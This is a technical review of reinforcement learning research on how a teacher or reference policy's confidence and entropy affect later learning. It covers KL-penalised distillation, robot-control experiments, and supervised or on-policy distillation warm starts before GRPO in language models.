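Mei and Osband's MNIST experiment resembles learning from a teacher that is confident and wrong. They first used supervised training to make a network give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for each correct digit. With the ordinary policy gradient, longer misleading training led to a higher final error, while with DG the final error was about the same in every case. They ran each setting 100 times, so this is fairly strong evidence that a more peaked starting policy slows ordinary reinforcement learning in a neural network, and that changing the gradient can prevent the slowdown, at least on a simple task with ten actions.

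### Entropy and the shape of the objective

A policy's entropy also affects how large a step training can safely take. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) studies the objective, which gives the expected reward for each setting of the policy's parameters. Training makes little progress if the objective is nearly flat, and if its slope changes abruptly, a step that works in one place is too large in another.

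Ahmed and colleagues began with a five-by-five grid that had a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Even with exact gradients, about a quarter of random starts ended at the worse reward. These solutions were nearly deterministic and lay in very flat regions, separated from the better solution by a valley of poor policies. When the researchers evaluated more random versions of the same policies, they found a path of steady improvement from the worse solution to the better one.

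They then trained simulated robots whose actions came from a normal distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution determines the policy's entropy, so they could set the entropy directly. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 adds 2.3 nats of entropy per action dimension.

For two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was ten times larger with the higher standard deviation. The more random policies also learned faster and reached final rewards 2 to 8 times as large. In Hopper, the curvature of the objective fluctuated rapidly during training when entropy was low and much less when it was high, which would explain why larger steps worked. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the change in scale from a larger standard deviation cannot fully account for the difference.

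The third robot, HalfCheetah, did not follow this pattern. Entropy had little effect on the curvature of its objective, its best learning rate did not rise in the same way, and all the policies reached similar final rewards. The benefit of a smoother objective therefore depends on the task. The policies were linear, and the researchers set the entropy by hand, so the experiment does not show whether a peak copied from a teacher has the same effect as a low standard deviation.

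### Vanishing gradients in language models

For language models, the spread of rewards is a better guide to slow learning than entropy. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that, for a single prompt,

size of gradient ≤ 6 · L · G · (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

L is the response length in tokens, and G is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the model's parameters. If a model's responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the reward is poor. In the two-action example, the change in the second logit, p(1 − p), exactly equals the variance of the reward.

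A nearly deterministic policy can get equal rewards for all its responses, but so can a model that spreads its probability over many different wrong responses. The second model has high entropy and still learns almost nothing. Razin and colleagues considered near-determinism unlikely in language models, except in extreme cases. They tested GPT-2 and T5, which came before the reasoning models in which Petrenko and colleagues later saw GRPO remove most of the entropy. Even so, a model can be nearly certain of each token without being certain of a long response. If it gives every token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.999, the whole response has a probability of about 0.37.

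Razin and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients in seven text-generation datasets. Three of them contained many prompts on which the model's rewards were low and almost identical. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, reinforcement learning improved mainly the prompts where the model's responses already differed in reward. The correlation between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning.

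Poor sampling could also explain that pattern, so they ran further tests with exact gradients. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their probability over several labels for each example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on those examples, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while the time supervised training needs grows no faster than log(1/s). In the 0.999/0.001 example, 1/s² is about 1,000 and log(1/s) is about 3.5, which matches the gap between 510 and 4 updates.

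Making the model more random did not help on NarrativeQA. The default version of reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101, compared with 0.077 at a higher temperature of 1.5 and 0.080 with the smallest entropy bonus tested. Razin and colleagues suggest that, with so many possible responses, added randomness is unlikely to lead a model towards the good ones.

A first stage of supervised fine-tuning raised the reward to 0.537. After a shorter stage, with 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after the full stage. Imitation can therefore speed up later learning when it makes some rewarded responses likely enough to appear, whether or not it also lowers entropy.

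## What happens when a student is penalised for departing from a confident teacher?

When training penalises a student for departing from its teacher, the teacher's confidence affects both how fast the student learns and which policy is best under the training objective. The best policy changes because an action the teacher almost never takes must earn enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. If actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot's joints, a very confident teacher can also make training unstable.

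### How much better must a rare action be?

Suppose the objective is the expected value of the student's action minus a reverse KL penalty of weight α:

objective = Σ_a S(a) · Q(a) − α · Σ_a S(a) · log[S(a) / T(a)]

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, which is the total reward expected after taking it, less any later penalties. Raising S(a) slightly changes the objective at the rate

Q(a) − α · (log[S(a) / T(a)] + 1)

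At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would improve the objective. Solving for S(a) gives

S(a) = T(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b T(b) · exp(Q(b)/α)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the same formula for a language model's whole responses. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result back to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

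The student's logit gap between a first and second action equals the teacher's gap minus (Q₂ − Q₁)/α, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the actions' values. If the teacher gives the two actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, its gap is 6.9, so the second action's value must exceed the first's by 6.9α before the student takes it half the time. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 2.2α is enough. Doubling the teacher's temperature halves the required difference.

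A forward KL penalty behaves differently. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives its best policy as

S(a) = α · T(a) / [λ − Q(a)]

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two actions, this formula puts the threshold for taking the second action half the time at 2α · [T(1) − T(2)], which never exceeds 2α however confident the teacher is. The table shows how often the student takes the second action under each penalty.

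| Second action's lead in value | Reverse KL, 0.9/0.1 teacher | Reverse KL, 0.999/0.001 teacher | Forward KL, 0.999/0.001 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2α | 0.451 | 0.007 | 0.501 |
| 4α | 0.858 | 0.052 | 0.750 |
| 6.907α | 0.991 | 0.500 | 0.855 |
| 10α | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.900 |

Compared with reverse KL, forward KL makes it easier for the student to start taking the rare action but harder to abandon the teacher's favourite. To cut the favourite's probability to 1 per cent, the rare action needs a lead of about 100α under forward KL and 11.5α under reverse KL.

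*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a reverse KL penalty keeps every action's probability above zero if the teacher's probabilities are all above zero, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This guarantee is weak when the teacher is confident, because an action with a probability of only 0.001 still satisfies it.

The penalty also preserves the teacher's preferences among equally good answers. If two correct answers have teacher probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0003, the formula multiplies both by the same factor, so the first stays a thousand times as likely as the second at any penalty weight. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of rare but correct answers in language models, and proposes reshaping the reference policy so that models produce them more often.

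With a small enough weight, however, the penalty hardly changes the best policy. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and α is 0.001. If the correct response needs ten tokens that the teacher gives a probability of 0.001 each, it is about 10³⁰ times less likely than the teacher's most likely response, which is incorrect. By the formula, the correct response needs a reward only 0.069 higher to become equally likely, and its reward is 1 higher. The formula describes the end of successful training, though. A student that starts as a copy of this teacher would practically never sample the correct response, so at such weights the main obstacle is slow learning from a peaked start rather than the penalty.

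### Confidence in continuous actions

A policy for a robot usually gives each action a normal distribution, whose mean and variance a neural network computes from the state. The variance expresses how confident the policy is. For a teacher with mean μ and variance σ², the log-probability of an action a changes with the action at the rate

∂ log T(a) / ∂a = −(a − μ) / σ²

The penalty therefore pulls the student back towards the teacher's mean with a strength inversely proportional to the variance. The best policy also moves less when the variance is smaller. If value rises with the action at a constant rate g, the formula above gives the teacher's distribution with its mean shifted by σ²g/α. The table shows both effects, along with the part of the KL that comes from the difference in means.

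| Teacher's variance | KL from a difference of 0.5 in the means | Pull at a distance of 0.5 | Shift in the best mean if g = 1 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 500 | 0.01 |

(The KL and the pull are before multiplication by α.)

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that teachers cloned from demonstrations tend to have very small variances in states outside those demonstrations. Cloning adjusts the mean and variance to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible, so in the demonstrated states the variance reflects how much the expert's actions vary. The loss does not encourage a large variance in other states, so the variance there depends on how the network extrapolates.

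In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the cloned teacher's variance was fairly small in the demonstrated states and close to zero away from them. Across five runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as cloning continued. Because the teacher was most confident where it had no data, the penalty would pull a student hardest towards its guesses there.

Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of variance alone by taking a teacher whose mean actions earned 60 per cent of the best possible reward and giving it a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. They then trained students on simulated walking and running tasks with a penalty for departing from this teacher. As the variance fell, the KL divergence and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and rewards stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer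 to represent.

Because the teacher's mean stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that a teacher's confidence can harm later learning. But with a constant variance, dividing that variance by ten strengthens the pull on the student's mean exactly as much as multiplying α by ten would. The harm could therefore come from a penalty that was too strong overall.

### Why a minimum variance was not enough

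The door-opening task better tests the effect of where the teacher is confident. Rudner and colleagues cloned teachers from 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, and the student earned a reward only for completing the task. The teachers all had the same mean, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time on its own, and differed only in how their variance depended on the state.

Students whose teachers had neural-network variances reached success rates of at most 20 per cent, and then got worse. The teachers' misplaced confidence left these students far worse than the teachers they were supposed to improve on. Students succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time when the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with the states in its data. Its variance rises as the new state becomes less like any of them.

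All the variances from single networks and from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, had a floor of about 0.01. This was the largest value in the earlier test, and it prevents the numerical explosion. But a floor makes the penalty as strong in a state the teacher has never seen as in one it knows well. At a distance of 0.5 from the mean, a variance of 0.01 gives a pull of 50 in both. If the variance rose to 1 in the unfamiliar state, the pull there would fall to 0.5. The student would then be free to learn from reward in that state, and the teacher could still guide it closely near the demonstrations. Raising the floor for every state would weaken the harmful pull, but it would also weaken the useful guidance.

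Other adjustments to the teacher helped little. An entropy bonus during cloning made the collapse less severe, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalising large network weights did not correct this either. Rudner and colleagues also tried a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. As it narrows, its pull on the student grows as one over the width, instead of one over the width squared. On one walking task, this did slightly better than learning without a teacher. On the door task and a task in which the hand turns a pen, the student learned nothing useful.

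The Gaussian process was practical for small sets of demonstrations but slowed as they grew. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a fixed amount of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 data points and 47 seconds with 15,000, while a neural-network teacher took about 12 seconds with either. Training on one demonstration of 1,000 data points matched the results from all fifteen.

### How far does the result extend?

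A student can still do well when the teacher's variance comes from a neural network. On HalfCheetah with all fifteen demonstrations, ensembles and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network both beat earlier methods, although the Gaussian process did best. With so many demonstrations, the student may spend less time in states where the teacher must extrapolate.

These results date from 2021–22, and no later study appears to have repeated the door test. The closest independent evidence comes from *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024), which tested a KL penalty towards a policy learned from earlier data. In a simulated kitchen, training was numerically unstable because that policy's standard deviation was very small in some states. In three mazes, the penalised version learned about as well as the alternative at first but levelled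 off at lower performance. The paper suggests this was because the penalised version had no entropy bonus and the penalty limited further improvement, so the maze results do not separate the effect of the teacher's confidence from these other factors.

*Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes policies with learned variances as often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. It proposes estimating the uncertainty in the weights of the network's last layer, which would be another way to make the variance depend on how much data the policy was trained on.

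Exploding gradients are mainly a problem for continuous actions. For a softmax policy, the pull on a logit grows with the gap between the teacher's logits, which is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If the student's probabilities are 0.5/0.5 and the teacher's are 0.999/0.001, the pull on each logit is 1.7 before multiplication by α. Making the teacher's second action a thousand times rarer only doubles the pull to 3.5, whereas dividing a normal distribution's variance by a thousand multiplies the pull by a thousand. Exploding gradients are therefore less of a risk for language models, but a confident reference can still pull a model towards bad guesses on text unlike its training data.

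### A less certain teacher that was also worse

In an earlier paper, *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019) directly compared a confident teacher with a less confident one. They trained students to cross a grid to a target. Each step reduced the reward by 1 and reaching the target added 100, so the best route was a straight line. The teacher recommended a longer route that zigzagged up and down. The student had to maximise its reward while keeping the average forward KL from the teacher below a limit.

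In each state, the first teacher gave one action a probability of about 98 per cent. The second was certain in some states and chose uniformly at random in the rest. Students of the less certain teacher earned slightly less on average, and their rewards varied more.

The second teacher's students may have done worse because of its bad advice, its lower confidence or both, so this comparison does not show that confidence helps. The second teacher recommended the same inefficient zigzag as the first and added random moves in even worse directions, and Nazari and colleagues describe it as the worse teacher overall. A fair test would flatten the teacher's probabilities without changing the quality of its policy, which is difficult because random moves usually reduce reward.

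The experiment does show how a limit on KL can keep a student's policy random, because the limit allows small departures in every state but firm disagreement in only a few. In a simplified case, there are two actions, the teacher is 98 per cent certain of one, and the average KL is limited to 0.2. A student that departs equally in every state can then take the other action 24 per cent of the time. Completely reversing the teacher's probabilities in one state produces a KL of 3.7 there, so the same limit allows that in only about one state in nineteen.

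Nazari and colleagues wanted the student to disagree firmly with the teacher in a few places, so they capped the largest penalties and added a constraint that kept the student's entropy low. With the confident teacher and a low enough cap, the student settled on the straight line. With higher caps, it kept one or two of the teacher's detours and otherwise went straight. The student of the less certain teacher needed a much lower cap to reduce the variation in its rewards, and even then its policy could remain random.

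### Reducing the teacher's weight over time

The simplest way to limit the teacher's pull on the student is to remove it once the student no longer needs help. Kickstarting does this with an imitation loss equivalent to forward KL. Schmitt and colleagues tested several schedules for the loss's weight on 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, including mazes and games of laser tag. The student was a large network, and the teacher was a smaller one. The teacher had finished training with a score of 39.7, on a scale where 100 is human performance. The table gives the student's scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames.

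| Weight of the imitation loss | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

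All the kickstarted students had a similar early lead. With a constant weight, the student then stayed near its teacher's level and finished more than 10 points below a student trained without a teacher. When the weight fell quickly to zero, the student kept the early benefit and reached a higher final score than it would have by learning alone. The automatic method trained a group of students in parallel, copied the settings of the more successful ones and varied them slightly. It also brought the weight close to zero after about 2 billion frames.

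When Schmitt and colleagues used a separate specialist teacher for each task, automatically adjusting the teachers' weights could also discard a bad teacher. The teacher for laser tag against one opponent had failed to learn because rewards were too rare. Its weight soon fell to zero, and the student mastered the task anyway, apparently using what it had learned from the specialist in games against three opponents. With all the specialists, the student reached a score of 73.8.

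The experiments did not vary the teachers' confidence, so they show the harm of staying close to a weaker teacher rather than a more confident one. Reducing the penalty's weight to zero removes the penalty, but a student that has already copied a sharp peak still has to unlearn it from reward. Schmitt and colleagues' students had an entropy bonus throughout, which may have helped them unlearn such peaks.

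### Keeping the teacher within the student's reach

Guided Policy Optimization (GPO), in which a better-informed guider trains alongside the learner that imitates it, limits the teacher instead of the penalty. In the full version of the method, Li and colleagues reset the guider to the learner's policy after each round. This stops the guider from becoming confident based on information the learner lacks. They prove that each round changes the learner as if it had been learning from reward directly, provided that the guider can represent any policy, uses a standard type of update, and returns exactly to the learner's policy.

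The two-door game without listening shows why this works. A fully trained teacher's choices don't reveal that a correct left door earns a reward of 2 and a correct right door only 1. Suppose instead that the guider and the learner both start at 0.5/0.5, and the guider makes one policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 1. Its probability of opening the left door rises to 0.731 when left is correct and falls to 0.378 when right is correct. The learner copies the average of the two, 0.554, and so moves towards the better door. This happens because the guider takes a larger step when the reward is larger, a difference that would disappear if the guider went on to become certain in both cases.

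In practice, returning fully to the learner's policy after every update would waste the guider's progress, so Li and colleagues developed two looser variants. GPO-penalty adds a KL penalty to the guider's objective, with a weight that rises when the guider gets too far from the learner and falls when it gets too close. The learner also learns from reward, scaled by the same weight, so it relies more on its own rewards when it cannot follow the guider.

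GPO-clip stops raising the guider's probability for an action once it exceeds the learner's by a set factor, and stops lowering it at a similar limit in the other direction. It pulls the guider back only when the guider's probability is outside this range. With a factor of 1.2, the guider can give an action a probability of 0.6 where the learner gives it 0.5, and with a factor of 10, it can give 0.5 where the learner gives 0.05.

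Li and colleagues tested both variants on their robot tasks with hidden joint speeds and noisy observations in the Brax simulator. GPO-clip generally did best, followed by GPO-penalty. A version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, came third; it used the full state only to estimate how well the learner was doing. A version of GPO whose learner only imitated the guider came fourth, so learning from reward as well helped. It still did better than a version in which the guider trained freely and the learner copied it, which supports the step that pulls the guider back.

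They also used 15 tasks from POPGym, a collection that includes card and board games in which the learner has to remember what it has seen. The guider received the information the learner had to remember. GPO-clip again usually did best, followed by GPO-penalty. Neither did especially well on BattleshipMedium or CountRecallHard, and both did worse than ordinary PPO on CountRecallHard.

These failures depended on how far the guider was allowed to get ahead of the learner. Loosening that limit helped on the easy versions of the two games but hurt on the harder ones, where the learner's memory network lost information it needed and the guider moved too far ahead for the learner ever to catch up. GPO can also fail if the guider learns too slowly, often because its extra information is inadequate.

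The limits apply to all differences between guider and learner, including which actions they prefer. GPO's success therefore supports keeping a teacher close to its student, but does not show how much of the benefit comes from limiting the teacher's confidence.

### Withholding advice in unfamiliar states

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) addresses teachers that are confident in unfamiliar states, a problem the minimum variance did not solve. Its teacher chooses the student's action directly instead of penalising departures, but only in states that resemble those it was trained on, and with a probability that declines over time.

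The teacher's action probabilities are a poor test of familiarity, because networks can give a very confident answer to an input unlike any they have seen. Deng and colleagues use the energy score instead. At a temperature of 1, this is

log Σ_a exp(θ(a))

where θ(a) is the teacher's logit for action a. Logits of 10 and 3.1 give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and so do logits of 2 and −4.9. The energy score is about 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it retains information about the overall level of the logits that the softmax removes.

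Deng and colleagues argue that this level reflects how often the teacher visited a state. Their proof treats the score as a model of the visited states. Ordinary policy training does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy and its rewards unchanged. They therefore added a training loss that raises the score in the teacher's states and lowers it in states that a random policy visits in the student's environment. The loss improved the results, but the method matched or beat the alternatives even without it.

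In one test, the teacher had learned to find a goal in the first of four connected rooms, while the student's goal could be in either the first or the third. The teacher was supposed to help only when the goal was in the first room. In another test, the student first had to find a key and unlock a door, which the teacher had never done. Averaged over ten runs of each test, the student learned faster with selective advice than with no teacher, advice in every state, kickstarting or two other methods.

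Raising the familiarity threshold at first improved learning by removing bad advice, but performance declined once the teacher withheld advice in more than about 70 per cent of the states it knew from training.

Deng and colleagues found similar benefits in a cooking game where the student had to make soups the teacher had not learned. In the harder of two kitchens, students advised in every state became unstable and got worse as training continued, while those given selective advice kept improving. Changing the kitchen layout made familiar recipes look less familiar, which made it harder to tell good advice from bad. These results came from three runs per setting.

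Familiarity also doesn't help if the state looks the same but the right action has changed, a limitation that Deng and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't help in TigerDoor either, where the teacher is familiar with both situations.

*Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) instead uses a model of earlier behaviour to propose several actions, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. It pulls the student towards that action only if it rates the action good enough, and adjusts the strength of the pull as it goes. This could filter out a confident but bad suggestion in a familiar state. However, the value estimates come from a neural network too, and they may be least reliable in the unfamiliar states where the teacher's advice is also unreliable.

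## Does a low-entropy start limit later reinforcement learning in language models?

Language models that start reinforcement learning with low entropy often finish with lower scores than models that start with higher entropy, but some catch up completely. Low entropy is therefore a useful warning sign, but whether it causes the lower scores is less clear, because the published comparisons also change the training problems, the loss or how thoroughly the model has memorised its examples.

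The final score is usually a better test of a starting model than the gain during reinforcement learning, because a model that imitation has damaged has more room to improve than one that already does well.

### Similar scores before reinforcement learning

*RL Starts before RL* compared three copies of Qwen3-8B whose average scores on eight text benchmarks were within 1.3 points of each other. One copy had no warm start. The other two learned from the larger Qwen3-32B, one through SFT on its correct solutions and the other through OPD with reverse KL. All three were then trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The entropies in the table cover only words typical of reasoning.

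| Warm start | Entropy (nats) | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.971 | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| SFT | 0.242 | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| OPD | 1.048 | 37.02 | 59.18 |

The SFT copy scored highest before reinforcement learning but lowest after it. The imitation stage left its final score 4.4 points below that of the copy with no warm start.

Low entropy could explain that result, but entropy cannot explain why the OPD copy finished 7.3 points ahead of the one with no warm start, because those two started with similar entropy. Each also solved about 80 per cent of a sample of training problems at least once in 64 attempts. The paper suggests that OPD helped by bringing the student's whole distribution closer to the teacher's. The SFT copy matched the teacher's top token slightly more often than the OPD copy (94.3 versus 93.8 per cent), but its other probabilities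 were further from the teacher's.

Each run stopped at signs of instability, such as a sudden change in entropy or a sharp drop in reward, so a copy's final score also depends on how long its training stayed stable.

Wang and colleagues extended their comparison of SFT and OPD to larger models. Their tasks have no single correct answer, so a judge model scores each response against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The table shows results on questions held out from training in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores.

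| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| SFT only | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| OPD only | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| OPD, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.634 |

For both Llama and Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning after SFT performed worse than reinforcement learning alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT helped a little and OPD helped more. OPD also gave the best results after reinforcement learning in the study's other five combinations of model and benchmark.

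The gains during reinforcement learning are less consistent. Llama's score rose by 0.055 when reinforcement learning followed SFT and by 0.133 when it followed OPD, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 0.094 and 0.091. The gain was larger after OPD in four of the seven combinations and after SFT in the other three. These differences are rough, since the scores for SFT or OPD alone may come from different checkpoints than the ones that reinforcement learning started from. Still, OPD seems to have had part of its final lead over SFT before reinforcement learning began.

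Wang and colleagues reported entropy throughout training only for Qwen2.5-3B. The best SFT and OPD runs for that model scored similarly on held-out questions. The differences were larger in the two models without entropy curves, so the study does not show that a larger entropy gap predicts greater harm.

### Changing the loss but not the data

SFT and OPD differ in their training text as well as their targets. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* by training both starting models on the same mathematics solutions with different losses. Their method, PSFT, stops pushing up a token's probability once it exceeds 1.28 times its value under a recent copy of the model. This prevents a few examples from changing the model abruptly.

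Under ordinary SFT, entropy dropped after each pass through the data. Under PSFT it changed smoothly and did not collapse. The researchers chose a checkpoint from each method by its mathematics score, then trained both with a variant of GRPO. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and start | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 47.99 | 52.40 | 4.41 |
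| Qwen2.5-7B, PSFT | 46.98 | 53.31 | 6.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 36.80 | 40.53 | 3.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PSFT | 35.93 | 41.77 | 5.84 |

The PSFT models kept higher entropy than the SFT models throughout reinforcement learning. Their scores started lower but rose faster and ended higher. The final leads were small, at 0.9 and 1.2 points, and one benchmark accounts for about 60 per cent of the Llama lead. But the PSFT models finished ahead on all six benchmarks for both base models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

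The PSFT and SFT models differed in more than entropy, however. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9 to 54.4, while PSFT lowered it only to 73.0. The PSFT model may have learned better from reward because it had kept more of its earlier abilities. The chosen Qwen checkpoints also had different amounts of training, 700 updates for SFT and 1,300 for PSFT.

A further experiment suggests that SFT limits later improvement in some way besides poor exploration. Zhu and colleagues followed both kinds of fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general responses, DPO raised the score of a Qwen3-4B model trained with SFT from 12.2 to 17.0 per cent, and that of a model given a longer period of PSFT from 12.0 to 19.3 per cent. DPO supplies both responses in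 each pair, so a failure to find better responses by sampling cannot explain the SFT model's smaller improvement.

### How much fine-tuning is too much?

Researchers can also compare checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run. These checkpoints share the same data and loss, and their entropy usually falls as training continues.

In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), Shi, Dang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to turn Singapore's building regulations into outlines of computer programs. They fine-tuned it on 664 examples for up to 14 epochs, or passes through the data, and started GRPO from six checkpoints, with three random seeds for each. The table shows the average number of edits needed to match the structure of a reference outline, so lower is better.

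| Epochs of SFT | Edits before GRPO | Edits after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.72 | 30.48 |
| 6 | 32.96 | 28.13 |
| 8 | 25.93 | 22.24 |
| 10 | 29.24 | 23.00 |
| 12 | 24.38 | Almost unchanged |

The checkpoints from epochs 8 and 10 started behind the one from epoch 12 but overtook it. The checkpoints from epochs 12 and 14 barely improved, and their entropy during generation fell almost to zero, while the entropy of those from epochs 8 and 10 stayed moderate. The checkpoint from epoch 4 had the highest entropy but finished worst, apparently because it had not yet learned enough about the task.

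Low entropy may have been especially harmful in this study because sampling during GRPO excluded any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. With only two possible tokens, sampling becomes deterministic once one token's probability exceeds about 0.91. A 0.999/0.001 policy would therefore never sample its second token, however many samples were drawn, although a 0.9/0.1 policy still could.

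The training objective also penalised departures from the fine-tuned model, with a weight of 0.04. If that model gave two actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the less likely action would need a reward about 0.28 higher to overcome the preference. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would need only 0.09 more. A difference of 0.28 is substantial because the main reward in this task ranged from 0 to 1. The later checkpoints might have improved with ordinary sampling and a weaker penalty.

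The change in entropy is clearer in a longer fine-tuning run. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs.

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Loss on the training examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 15.2% | 15.8% |

The two checkpoints were almost equally accurate, but the one trained for 32 epochs gained much less from reinforcement learning, both on tasks like those in training and on other tasks.

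The 32-epoch model had larger gradients than the 2-epoch model throughout reinforcement learning, yet its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. This does not fit the simplest account of a peaked policy, in which learning is slow because the average gradient is tiny. Successive gradients may have pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out.

Other studies have also found that the best fine-tuned model can be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, but the size of the effect varies. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the checkpoint with the highest score before GRPO led to the worst result in every seed. A model with one epoch of SFT reached a pass@10 of 0.806 (it solved 80.6 per cent of problems at least once in ten attempts). The checkpoint that had scored highest before GRPO peaked 0.325 lower.

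A model given 5.8 epochs of SFT fell to 2 per cent accuracy by update 200. A failure to explore should only stop accuracy from rising, so this fall suggests that training had also become unstable. Every version of another model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, improved under GRPO, and four amounts of SFT led to similar pass@10 scores, between 0.80 and 0.91. Heavy fine-tuning evidently harms some models much more than others.

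Wang and colleagues found a similar variation between models. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on held-out medical questions if they had received more SFT first, while the result for Qwen2.5-3B was less clear. More OPD did not cause the same decline. The SFT runs also collapsed more often, which may partly reflect training-inference mismatch.

The choice of fine-tuning loss matters as well as the length of fine-tuning. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT, a variant of SFT that weights tokens by their probability, produced stronger models than ordinary SFT, but those models gained less from reinforcement learning. The shortfall was greatest in pass@16, which benefits most from a wider range of solutions.

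### Large differences in entropy with similar results

The strongest evidence against a general limit comes from a model that reads images as well as text. Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, prepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B for geometry problems with OPD or one of two versions of SFT. One version aimed for the best geometry results, and the other stopped early to preserve performance on other problems. All three models then trained with GRPO. The table gives each model's best accuracy on the geometry validation set during GRPO.

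| Start | Entropy early in GRPO (nats) | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@16 after GRPO | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | 0.10–0.16 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 53.6% |
| SFT for geometry | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 53.8% |
| SFT stopped early | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 53.1% |

OPD started with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the two SFT models, and the gap narrowed but remained after almost 680 updates. OPD also started 2.0 and 5.2 points ahead of them in pass@16, although only the larger lead was statistically clear. After GRPO, the three models were within 1.1 points of each other on pass@16 and within 0.7 on accuracy. Their pass@16 was also nearly the same on MathVista, a different set of visual mathematics problems.

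The SFT models reached their best accuracy after 340 updates, compared with 559 for OPD, so low entropy did not noticeably slow them down. Their entropy was as low as that of Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model. The two studies measured different models on different text, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the results are evidence against a universal entropy threshold below which reinforcement learning stops working.

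The geometry benchmark may be a poor test of the difference between the starts because it may leave too little room for improvement. Shen notes that specialised methods for the same model and problems also score around 53 to 55 per cent, so runs from the different starts may have reached a limit set by the model, the problems or the usual training methods.

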